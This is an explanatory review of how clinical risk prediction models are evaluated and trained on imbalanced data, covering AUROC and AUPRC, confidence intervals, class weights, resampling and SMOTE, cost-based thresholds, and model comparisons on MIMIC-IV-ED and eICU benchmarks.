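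Of the five patients used earlier to explain the AUROC, two have the outcome, with estimates of 30% and 8%, and three do not, with estimates of 12%, 5% and 2%. The positive predictive value is 1/1 at the first patient with the outcome and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.83, the same as the AUROC. Replacing each patient without the outcome with ten identical ones lowers the prevalence from 40% to 6%. The AUROC stays at 0.83, but average precision falls to 0.58 because ten patients without the outcome now rank above the second patient with it.

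*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* points out that random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence. Its AUPRC, however, is about equal to the prevalence. The eICU mortality model of Sheikhalishahi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.837 and an AUPRC of 0.485, and the AUPRC is much better than it looks because it should be compared with the prevalence of death rather than with 0.5. AUPRC values from hospitals with different prevalence are therefore not comparable. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for testing models, warns of the same problem when researchers compare groups of patients.

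Researchers commonly consider the AUPRC better suited to rare outcomes than the AUROC. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on finding a rare heart condition, gives two common reasons. When patients without the condition vastly outnumber those with it, even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms, and average precision, an estimate of the AUPRC, is sensitive to them. Average precision also gives more weight to the top of the ranked list, which contains the patients a screening tool would flag. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* adds that a model can have a high AUROC and still be wrong about most of the patients it ranks highest.

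McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They start by writing both measures in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share flagged at t]

FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t, and the averages are over the risk estimates of patients who have the outcome. Prevalence is fixed for a given set of patients, so the difference that matters for choosing a model is the division by the share of patients flagged. That share is small at high thresholds, so false positives there count for more.

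McDermott and colleagues then consider a single mistake, in which a patient without the outcome ranks just above one who has it. Swapping the two raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere on the list. Average precision depends on where the mistake is. In the 10,000 ED visits, if 450 of the top 2,001 patients have the outcome, swapping first and second place would raise it over 4,000 times as much as swapping places 2,000 and 2,001. But a hospital that most fears missing someone cares about the patients near the lower threshold. The paper concludes that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, and that the rarity of the outcome is not enough to decide it.

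Their last argument is that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair, because patients from a group with higher prevalence tend to fill the top of the list, and improvements for that group can be rewarded at the expense of others. They prove this for a model that is perfectly calibrated in the lower-prevalence group, when the outcome is rare enough there. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting by AUPRC helped the higher-prevalence group more, and in the more realistic version the AUROC of the lower-prevalence group fell. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four datasets, one of them from MIMIC, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and the effect was mild where prevalence differed more.

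The best reply is that, in clinical use, a score with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. Covino and colleagues found a real case, in which NEWS had a higher AUROC than REMS (0.782 against 0.752). At the cut-offs chosen to give a positive predictive value of at least 10%, their results imply the following for 10,000 patients aged 80 or over.

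| Score | Patients found, of 243 | False alarms | Net benefit if staff accept nine false alarms per patient found |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | 101 | 898 | 0.0001 |
| REMS | 83 | 459 | 0.0032 |

Here the score with the lower AUROC is the better choice, unless the hospital would accept about 24 more false alarms for each extra patient found. This can happen only when the two models' ROC curves cross. If one curve is never below the other, the AUROC and AUPRC rank the models in the same order, as *Resolving power* (2023) explains.

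Some decisions depend mainly on which patients rank highest. Flores and colleagues consider both areas under the curve suitable when a hospital has a limited number of places, such as ICU beds, and does not know in advance how many. McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend the AUPRC when false positives have very serious consequences and fairness between groups is not a concern, and they do not object to reporting both.

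As McDermott and colleagues argue, a rare outcome is not in itself a reason to prefer the AUPRC, though their critics are right that the AUROC doesn't measure the number of false alarms. The AUPRC measures that number only indirectly, since its average includes thresholds that no hospital would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues, who object strongly to the AUROC, instead recommend reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at each realistic threshold.

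### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures in guidance that *The Lancet Digital Health* published as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). They asked whether each measure is proper, and whether it either sticks to statistical performance or takes proper account of the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and F1 was the only one to meet neither. They recommend four things for every study:

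- the AUROC
- a smoothed calibration plot
- net benefit, shown as a decision curve
- a plot of the risk estimates for patients with and without the outcome

The guidance objects to F1 and the AUPRC mainly because both ignore true negatives. In the ED example, neither calculation includes the 7,526 patients whom the model correctly does not flag. The formula for net benefit also omits them, but it weights each false alarm by the harm of treating someone who could have been a true negative. The guidance also says that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation and mixes discrimination with usefulness.

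Sensitivity and positive predictive value are optional in this scheme. They should be more prominent for an ED or ICU alarm, because the staff who respond need to know how many alarms to expect.

### How certain is a result based on few events?

All these measures are estimates from a limited number of patients. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method whose intervals would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For sensitivity, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of patients with the outcome) on either side of the estimate. Patients without the outcome don't enter the formula, so a very large test set can still give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity if few patients have the outcome.

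| Test set | Patients with the outcome | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 88,287 visits, the ED benchmark's test set | about 5,200 | 79% to 81% |
| 10,000 visits at 5.93% | 593 | 77% to 83% |
| 10,000 visits at 1.85% | 185 | 74% to 86% |
| 1,000 visits at 5.93% | 59 | 70% to 90% |

Van Calster and colleagues cite an early rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 events, and note that more specific calculations now exist. The small eICU hospitals have only about 25 deaths each. At one of them, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 96%.

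When a measure such as the AUPRC has no simple formula for its confidence interval, researchers often use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new set of the same size. They calculate the measure on the new set, repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method fails when there are very few events. If only ten patients in the test set had the event and the model identified all ten, no redrawn set can contain a miss, so the bootstrap interval for sensitivity runs from 100% to 100%, while an exact calculation gives 69% to 100%.

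Researchers must draw whole patients rather than rows of the table, as with repeat admissions. In a task with hourly predictions, drawing single hours would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

The AUPRC is usually harder to estimate precisely than the AUROC because it depends heavily on a few patients with the highest predicted risk. In the results of Sheikhalishahi and colleagues, the interval for the AUPRC (0.465 to 0.504) was three times as wide as the one for the AUROC (0.831 to 0.844) on the same patients.

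Two models can perform differently even when their confidence intervals overlap. Covino and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.782 for NEWS (0.767 to 0.798) and 0.776 for NEWS2 (0.761 to 0.791), yet the difference was statistically significant. Both AUROCs come from the same patients, so an unusually easy or difficult sample would have raised or lowered both. Researchers should therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself. A difference of 0.006 is still too small to justify choosing one score over the other.

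## Class weights, resampling and decision thresholds for imbalanced labels

Many researchers respond to a rare outcome by changing the training data to make the outcome more common. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning models for surgery, found 131 studies in which the rarer class made up less than 20% of the data. More than half made no correction. Those that resampled mostly oversampled the rarer class, usually with SMOTE. Whether any correction is needed depends on how the imbalance has affected the model, and researchers use the word "imbalance" for at least three problems.

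### Too few events, the wrong threshold, or too many classes

Sometimes the problem is that too few patients have the outcome. *Imbalanced classification*, a tutorial from the software company Probabl, says to expect unstable and overfitted models when a dataset has fewer than about 1,000 cases of the rare event, however large it is overall. The critical outcome in the public ED benchmark has a prevalence of only 5.93%, but its 26,174 cases are plenty for most models. Death in the ED has only 377 cases, well below the tutorial's figure of about 1,000. Copying or reweighting those patients adds no information. More data, a broader outcome or a simpler model might help.

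A model trained on plenty of events can still flag nobody, because most software turns a risk estimate into a yes or a no at a threshold of 50%. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated an outcome with a prevalence of 1%. At the 50% threshold, their logistic regression models typically had a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. Hardly any simulated patient had a true risk above 50%, so the problem was the choice of threshold and not the low risk estimates.

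Diagnosis prediction is harder, because there can be hundreds of classes and most of them have few patients. Brima and Atemkeng (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability*, used MIMIC-IV-ED to predict each patient's main diagnosis, the broader group of codes it belongs to, and where the patient went next. They excluded classes with fewer than a minimum number of patients, and varied that minimum to change the degree of imbalance. Macro F1 generally fell as imbalance increased, and exact diagnosis was the most sensitive of the three tasks. But including rarer classes also gives a model more classes to choose from, so the experiment can't separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having more classes. Changing weights or thresholds won't make a model reliable for a diagnosis that only five patients had. Grouping the codes did make the results more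 stable, probably because it merges several tiny classes into one with enough patients.

### How to measure imbalance

Brima and Atemkeng use three measures. In the formulas, K is the number of classes and f is the share of patients in a class.

- Imbalance ratio = size of the largest class / size of the smallest class
- Coefficient of variation of class frequency = standard deviation of the shares / mean of the shares
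- Normalised entropy = −(sum of f × log f over all classes) / log K

When all classes are the same size, the imbalance ratio is 1, the coefficient of variation is 0 and normalised entropy is 1. Normalised entropy falls towards 0 as one class makes up more of the data. In the ED benchmark, 415,263 visits did not have the critical outcome and 26,174 did, so the imbalance ratio is 15.9. The table compares this task with a three-way prediction of how an ED stay ends, using the counts in MIMIC-IV-ED's main table.

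| Task | Class sizes | Imbalance ratio | Coefficient of variation | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical outcome | 415,263 / 26,174 | 15.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Admitted, died in the ED, or anything else | 158,010 / 377 / 266,700 | 707 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second task is far more imbalanced by the imbalance ratio but less imbalanced by the other two measures, because its two large classes are fairly similar in size and the 377 deaths hardly affect an average. For a researcher who cares about those deaths, the ratio is more useful than the other two measures, and the count of 377 is the most useful figure. The coefficient of variation is also hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of classes, since its maximum for K classes is √(K − 1), which is 1 for two classes and 10 for 101.

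### Giving rare classes more weight

Fitting a model means minimising a loss, which is a penalty for the gap between the risk estimates and what happened. For a patient who had the outcome, the usual penalty is −log(risk estimate), and for one who didn't it is −log(1 − risk estimate). Class weights multiply these penalties, so that mistakes on the rare class cost more. Brima and Atemkeng describe three ways to set them for a class with n of the N patients:

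- Inverse-frequency weight = N / (K × n)
- Median-frequency weight = median class share / this class's share
- Effective-number weight, which is proportional to (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses

Inverse-frequency weighting gives the two classes the same total weight by assigning 8.43 to each patient with the critical outcome and 0.53 to each patient without it. If the model estimates a 10% risk for a patient who has the outcome, weighting raises the penalty from 2.3 to 19.4. For a patient without the outcome and the same estimated risk, the penalty falls from 0.11 to 0.06.

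Median-frequency and inverse-frequency weighting give classes the same relative weights, although median-frequency weighting is meant to stop rare classes from dominating. Both methods divide a constant by the class's share of the data, and only the constant differs. With two classes, the constant is also the same.

Effective-number weights behave differently because they are based on the assumption that each extra patient in a large class adds less new information than the one before. The table shows the weights for three invented diagnoses, with the weight for the most common diagnosis set to 1.

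| Patients with the diagnosis | Inverse or median frequency | Effective number, β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 200 |

A weight of 10,000 lets five patients, one of whom may have the wrong code, strongly influence the whole model. Brima and Atemkeng warn that very large weights can make training unstable for this reason. The effective-number method gives less extreme weights, but they depend heavily on β. For the critical outcome, a patient with the outcome counts 1.08 times as much as one without it when β is 0.9999, and 4.3 times as much when β is 0.99999. Readers therefore need to know β to tell whether a study gave the classes meaningfully different weights.

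### Removing, copying and inventing patients

Resampling changes the training set. Random undersampling keeps every record with the outcome and a random selection of the others. Balancing the ED benchmark's critical outcome this way would discard about 389,000 of the 415,263 visits without it. Random oversampling keeps every record and repeatedly draws from those with the outcome until the classes are equal, so each ED visit with the critical outcome would appear about 16 times on average.

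SMOTE creates artificial patients instead of exact copies:

1. Take a patient who had the outcome.
2. Find the five most similar patients who also had it.
3. Pick one of the five at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and place the artificial patient that fraction of the way from the first patient to the second:

new patient = first patient + λ × (second patient − first patient)

If the first patient has a pulse of 112, the second has 120 and λ is 0.25, the artificial patient has a pulse of 114, which is believable. But if the first patient came by ambulance (1) and the second walked in (0), the artificial one has an ambulance value of 0.75. Versions of SMOTE for mixed data avoid this problem, but they can still create a combination of laboratory results halfway between two illnesses that no real patient could have.

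All three methods belong inside the training set only, since resampling before the split leaks test patients into training.

### Why balancing inflates the risk estimates

Suppose 1,000 visits have the same measurements, and 128 of those patients have the critical outcome. The true risk for this group is 12.8%. Undersampling keeps all 128 but only about one in 15.9 of the other 872, or 55. The outcome then occurs in 128 of the remaining 183 patients, so a model trained on them estimates a risk of 70%.

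The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If p is the prevalence, the odds of the outcome for a patient with particular measurements are:

true odds = (how common the measurements are with the outcome / how common they are without it) × p / (1 − p)

In a balanced dataset the last factor is 1 and the rest is unchanged. Therefore:

balanced odds = true odds × (1 − p) / p

With two classes, balancing multiplies the predicted odds of the rare outcome by the imbalance ratio. If a balanced model estimates a probability of 70%, the odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Dividing by an imbalance ratio of 15.9 gives corrected odds of 0.147, which is a probability of 0.147 / 1.147, or about 13%.

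| True risk | Estimate after balancing, prevalence 5.93% | Estimate after balancing, prevalence 1.85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 35% |
| 5% | 45% | 74% |
| 10% | 64% | 85% |
| 30% | 87% | 96% |

The 71-year-old woman with the cough had an estimated risk of 9.7% on arrival. At a prevalence of 5.93%, a balanced model would estimate her risk at 63%, and a doctor who read that figure as her actual risk might send her straight to the ICU. If the hospital kept its 10% threshold with the balanced model, it would flag every patient with a true risk above 0.7%.

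The correction works well when a few conditions roughly hold. Resampling must choose patients at random within each class, so that the sickest, for instance, are no more likely to be selected than the others. The model must estimate the risks in the balanced data accurately. The value of p must be the prevalence among the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, and within each class those patients must resemble the training patients. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, applied a correction of this kind to logistic regression and tree-based models trained on balanced data, in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the same models without it, and had the same AUROC.

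SMOTE breaks the random-selection assumption. Its artificial patients all lie between real ones, so it changes the mix of measurements among patients with the outcome as well as their number. Changing p back can't undo that. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested the formula on models trained after SMOTE and measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between estimated and observed risk across ten bands of risk. The error rose from 0.090 to 0.096 after the correction. This is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems, because the same type of model already had an error of 0.082 without SMOTE, and no adjustment for prevalence could have removed that part.

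Class weights inflate estimates for the same reason that oversampling does. In logistic regression, giving a patient a weight of 16 has exactly the same effect on the fit as including 16 copies of that patient.

### What the simulations found

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested logistic regression in 24 simulated scenarios, with training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and outcome rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new simulated patients. They also fitted models to real data on ovarian tumours. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE never gave a higher median AUROC than training on the original data, and undersampling often gave a lower one.

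The formula gives the expected error in the estimates after balancing. The calibration intercept should be −log((1 − p) / p) instead of 0, and the results closely match this value.

| Prevalence in training | Intercept the formula predicts | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 19% (ovarian tumours) | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

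On the ovarian data, a model trained on the original records had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96% at the 50% threshold. Balancing the classes raised sensitivity to about 70% and lowered specificity to about 75%, which many papers would report as an improvement. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in its training data, had much the same effect. The formula implies this because a predicted risk of 50% from a balanced model corresponds to a true risk equal to the prevalence.

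Logistic regression is a simple model, so the finding might not have applied to others. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with six algorithms, training each with four different corrections and with none, for a total of 30 models in each of 18 scenarios. Models trained on the original data had equal or better calibration than the corrected models in every scenario. The effect on ranking depended on the algorithm. At a prevalence of 2%, every correction improved the AUROC of random forests, which average many decision trees, and of support vector machines, which look for a boundary between the classes. All four lowered it for XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to fix earlier errors.

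Carriero and colleagues also predicted death within 90 days of ICU admission for 34,098 patients in MIMIC-III. They trained on only 976 patients, 166 of whom had died, and tested on the rest. Every model with an imbalance correction overestimated risk. Corrections improved the ranking of patients by risk only for support vector machines, and only slightly. A random forest trained on the original data ranked patients best.

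### Ten clinical datasets, including eICU

Simulated patients are tidier than real ones, so Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets, changing only the class balance of the training data. They invited the original developers of several published models to do the retraining. They report a total of 605,842 patients, but this counts eICU's 200,859 stays as patients, and eICU has only 139,367 patients.

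Balancing changed the AUROC very little, with a median change of −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score typically got worse, rising by 0.029 to 0.080. In a dataset on 48-hour mortality in a Mannheim intensive care unit, where 4.6% of the daily records were positive, undersampling barely changed the AUROC (0.88, against 0.89 without it) but raised the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have given a better Brier score, 0.044.

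The eICU task was to predict whether a patient's next blood glucose reading would be dangerously low, which happened in 1.85% of 3.7 million readings. It is the only one of the ten tasks where a correction clearly improved the AUROC.

| Training data for the random forest | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| Random oversampling | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
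| Random undersampling | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.118 | 0.56 |
| SMOTE | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.020 | 0.27 |

A researcher who reported only the AUROC would choose undersampling, even though its estimates are far too high and its Brier score is more than six times that of a constant estimate (0.018). Correcting for prevalence would probably fix most of this, but it wouldn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC would stay at 0.91 and the AUPRC at 0.19. The undersampled model would still do worse than the original at the very top of the list, which is the part that matters for an alarm with few false positives. The original model also needs recalibration before anyone uses its estimates, because its calibration slope of 0.11 means that they are much too extreme.

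Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, with equal numbers in both classes. Partial balancing would distort the estimates less because it would multiply the odds by a smaller factor.

### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often failed to undo the harm, whereas Liu found that a single step removed it. Their results on five public datasets, averaged over random forests and gradient boosting (the family that includes XGBoost), were as follows.

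| Training | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies recalibrated in different ways. Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, which moves every estimate up or down by the same amount on the log-odds scale. This doesn't correct estimates that are too extreme, as they often were after oversampling. Platt scaling also adjusts the slope. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing step function, so it can correct errors that differ between low and high risks. Both methods need held-out patients with known outcomes, and Liu set aside 30% of the training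 data for them. Holding out 30% leaves enough of the ED benchmark's 26,174 critical cases for training, but it would probably leave too few in a study of the 377 deaths in the department.

Liu's results show that recalibration can repair the calibration damage from SMOTE, but not that SMOTE followed by recalibration is worth doing, because Liu never recalibrated the models trained on the original data. Those models had a calibration error of 0.052 without recalibration, and Platt scaling would probably have reduced it too. SMOTE also lost its ranking advantage after recalibration, as the AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.848, just below the 0.850 of the models trained on the original data.

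The small harm that Liu reports from SMOTE also needs careful interpretation. In four of the five datasets, the rarer class made up between 24% and 35% of the records, so balancing could cause little distortion. The fifth had only 34 positive cases among 2,417. Its error after undersampling reached 0.395, which Liu attributes mainly to having only about 50 training records left. Liu's evidence is a second model, trained on a balanced random sample of the same size, which had an error of 0.397. But that sample is also undersampled, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having few records from the effect of changing the prevalence. Inflated odds alone would produce an error of roughly this size in a model that ranks patients poorly.

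Liu also concludes from the low error with class weights that the harm comes from changing the training data, not from reweighting the loss. But the error with weights differs from the error with oversampling by only 0.006, and deep decision trees may hide the effect of weights, since a branch that contains only one class gives the same estimate regardless of the weights. In a logistic regression, weights would distort the estimates as much as copying cases does.

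The two studies are therefore compatible. Recalibration with a slope can usually correct the estimates if there are enough events, but it brings the model back to where a recalibrated model trained on the original data would have started. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that balancing and then recalibrating is worthwhile only if balancing improves the model's ranking of patients.

### Where rebalancing may still help

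The case for oversampling is strongest for weaker models. Intharah and colleagues describe an independent benchmark of 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUROC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. The benchmark did not include strong tree ensembles, class weights or tuned thresholds. In their own tests, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5% of comparisons when they scored models by a combination of sensitivity and specificity at the default threshold, but in only 49.7% by AUROC and 34.3% by AUPRC. Tuning the threshold of a random forest or gradient boosting model without resampling gave a better balance of sensitivity and specificity than SMOTE did.

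Among 110 applications of SMOTE that Intharah and colleagues read in full, only 9 compared it with class weights or a tuned threshold, and only 2 checked calibration. These omissions explain why so many papers report that SMOTE works.

Random forests may be an exception among stronger models. The eICU glucose result suggests this, and Carriero and colleagues also found that undersampling followed by recalibration sometimes gave random forests and support vector machines slightly better ranking and calibration. They ask whether such a small gain justifies discarding most patients' data. This objection is weaker with millions of hourly ICU records, because neighbouring hours from one patient are so similar that discarding some loses little information, and training becomes much faster.

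Newer models seem to gain less from oversampling. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, makes predictions for a new table without further training. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) tested several corrections on version 2.5. On most datasets, moving the threshold gave the highest average of the two classes' accuracies, with undersampling close behind, while oversampling did worse than no correction. Intharah and colleagues tested version 3.5 on 38 tasks and found that SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and worsened its Brier score.

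There is less evidence for tasks with many classes. Intharah and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 40 methods on 57 datasets, in which resampling was more competitive with several classes than with two, though no method was best everywhere. This gives researchers predicting diagnosis groups some reason to try resampling. If the resampling was random, they can still apply the prevalence correction by multiplying each class's estimate by the class's true share divided by its share in the resampled training data, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

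Under TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, researchers who use any of these methods should state why and how they did so, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

If the risk estimates are reliable, the threshold follows from how bad each kind of mistake is. Let B be the benefit of flagging a patient who has the outcome, and C the cost of flagging one who doesn't. For a patient with risk r, flagging is worthwhile when r × B is greater than (1 − r) × C, so the threshold is:

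threshold = C / (B + C)

Net benefit uses the same trade-off. If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. If B is 19 times C, the threshold is 5%, which flags the woman with the cough on arrival. A 50% threshold would be right only if a needless check were as bad as a missed death.

Balancing the data and keeping the 50% threshold also sets a trade-off between false alarms and missed patients, but nobody chooses it deliberately. It amounts to using a threshold equal to the prevalence, which means accepting 15.9 false alarms per patient found for the critical outcome and 53 for low blood glucose in eICU. These ratios depend on prevalence, not on a nurse's workload or the harm of missing a patient. If the critical outcome became half as common, the same procedure would mean accepting about twice as many false alarms per patient found, even though missing a patient would be no worse than before.

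If staff time limits a critical care team to reviewing 20 ED patients a day, the hospital may flag the 20 with the highest estimated risk. Inflated estimates don't affect that choice, because only the order matters. The team should still look at the calibrated risk of the twentieth patient. If it is 1%, the last few reviews are going to people who are very unlikely to need them. If it is 25%, patients who need a review are probably going without one.

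Researchers should set the threshold before they see the test results, using validation data and the views of the staff who will answer the alarms. One well-calibrated model can also support several decisions at different thresholds. A hospital could ask nurses to repeat the vital signs of any patient with a predicted risk above 5%, which takes a few minutes, and call the critical care team only when the risk is above 20%.

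## Choosing between kinds of model

For the MIMIC-IV-ED and eICU data, researchers usually choose between logistic regression, boosted trees and recurrent neural networks. Since about 2024, they have also tried models pretrained on other data. Boosted trees have been hard to beat. Several recent papers report higher scores, but in most of them the newer model received information that the trees didn't.

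### How each kind of model produces a risk estimate

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, so one extra breath per minute raises the log-odds by the same amount in every patient. If a fast pulse is more worrying in an older patient, the model can't reflect that unless the researcher adds a column combining pulse and age.

Boosted trees find such combinations automatically. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives each final group a number. Boosting starts from the overall log-odds and adds hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. In a simplified model with two trees, the starting value is −2.76, the log-odds at a prevalence of 5.93%. One tree adds 0.4 for patients who breathe more than 20 times a minute, and the other adds 0.3 for patients over 65 with a pulse above 100 (both increments are invented). The 71-year-old woman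 with the cough meets both conditions on arrival, so her total is −2.06 and her estimated risk is 11.3%.

A recurrent network processes a stay in time order. At each hour it combines the new measurements with a list of numbers that summarises the earlier hours:

summary now = f(measurements now, summary one hour ago)

A final step turns the latest summary into a risk estimate. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a common version with extra controls over what the summary keeps. It can use the rise in the woman's breathing rate from 22 to 26 directly, whereas a tree model needs the researcher to add the change as a separate column.

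Unlike all of these, TabPFN and TabICL make predictions without changing any of their weights. The researcher gives the model the whole training table, including the labels, along with the new patient's row, and the model outputs a probability. This works because its developers already trained it to fill in missing labels on artificial tables. According to Brima and Atemkeng, TabPFN was trained on about 130 million of these tables, which took roughly two weeks on eight graphics processors. A hospital that uses the finished model doesn't have to repeat that training.

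### The emergency department baseline

The public ED benchmark from 2022 is still the usual starting point for work on MIMIC-IV-ED. Its developers compared early warning scores, logistic regression, tree models and three neural networks on the same 88,287 test visits. They also used AutoScore, a program that picks a few variables and converts them to points that staff can add up.

| Model | AUROC for critical outcome | AUROC for hospitalisation |
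|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| AutoScore points | 0.846, with 7 variables | 0.793, with 10 variables |

None of the neural networks did better than gradient boosting, even though the boosting software ran on its default settings. The developers attribute this to the relatively small number of inputs in ED data. Triage also provides only one set of vital signs, so an LSTM has almost no sequence to work with.

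The points-based score performs surprisingly close to the flexible models. The true difference in performance may be even smaller, because some patients appear in both the training and test sets, and a flexible model can benefit from this overlap far more than a short list of points can. A hospital could reasonably prefer the score because staff can see exactly why a patient has a high total.

Every method did much worse at predicting a return to the ED within 72 hours than at predicting the other two outcomes. A random forest's most important input was the length of the ED visit, while triage level, which matters a great deal for the other outcomes, contributed little. Whether someone comes back probably depends on their home circumstances and follow-up care, and a more complex model can't make up for the database having little information on either.

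### The intensive care baseline

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues built the 2020 eICU benchmark around an LSTM with 20 input variables. They compared it with regression (logistic for yes-or-no outcomes, linear for length of stay) and a single-layer neural network, but did not test boosted trees.

| Task | Measure | Regression | One-layer network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, from the first 24 hours | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
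| Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours | AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Death within the next 24 hours, every hour | AUROC | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Time left in the ICU, every hour | Average error in days | 1.29 | 1.27 | 0.53 |

APACHE reached 0.77 on the first task, well below the 0.88 that its developers found for APACHE IV. The benchmark includes only stays of at least 48 hours, which probably explains part of the difference.

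On the two tasks that use a fixed window, the LSTM's lead over a very simple network is one or two hundredths. Its lead on the hourly tasks looks much larger, but those results come from a bidirectional LSTM, which processes each stay both forwards and backwards. At hour 10 of a 36-hour stay, the backward half has already processed the following 26 hours of records, which would not yet exist at the bedside. The number of remaining records nearly determines how long the patient will stay, and the records from a dying patient's final hours contain a good deal of information about the outcome. The mortality tasks avoid this problem because the model makes its prediction at the end of the window.

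The fourth task, assigning 25 groups of diagnosis codes, also seems easier than it sounds, because the inputs include the admission diagnosis. The model often only has to translate "admitted with a stroke" into the matching code. The average AUROC was 0.80, ranging from 0.62 for uncomplicated diabetes to 0.94 for stroke and similar conditions. With numerical measurements alone, the average fell to 0.67.

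The benchmark therefore shows that an LSTM can beat regression on ICU data, by a modest margin where the comparison is fair. It can't show how an LSTM compares with boosted trees. Later work on eICU has partly answered that question, and the trees did well.

### One study on both databases

Brima and Atemkeng tested the same set of models on both MIMIC-IV-ED and eICU, which is unusual. They defined seven tasks, each with several classes, and created different degrees of imbalance by dropping classes with fewer than a minimum number of patients.

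| Database | What the models predict | Minimum class sizes | Task and size combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Main diagnosis; diagnosis group; where the patient went next | 15 | 45 |
| eICU | Length of stay; severity; where the patient went next; use of resources | 8 | 32 |

The researchers tested six families of model: single decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, TabPFN version 2.6, TabICL and TabNet, which is a neural network that relies mainly on a few inputs at each step. They ran the four families that need training without class weights and with each of three weighting schemes, which made 16 configurations. TabPFN and TabICL, run unmodified, brought the total to 18. The researchers tuned each trainable model with 100 trials per dataset, repeated every experiment ten times and ranked the configurations by macro F1.

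On MIMIC-IV-ED, the two pretrained models had the best average ranks, and XGBoost was competitive. On eICU, XGBoost ranked first, but the paper is inconsistent about which models came second. Its results section lists TabPFN and TabICL, while its discussion lists random forests and decision trees. TabNet generally ranked low on both databases and took the longest to train. No weighting scheme was best in every setting. Weights based on the effective number of patients worked well in many settings, but unweighted tree models often did just as well.

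This is the fairest comparison of XGBoost and pretrained tabular models on these databases, because all the models had the same inputs and XGBoost was properly tuned. However, average ranks don't show how large the differences are. A model that beats the others by 0.001 every time gets the same rank as one that beats them by 0.1.

The experiment is less convincing about imbalance itself because dropping rare classes also reduces the number of classes. Random guessing among equally common classes would score about 0.5 with two classes, 0.1 with ten and 0.002 with 500. Keeping the same classes throughout and removing patients from some of them could have isolated the effect of imbalance. This flaw doesn't affect the ranking of models, since they all used the same classes within each combination.

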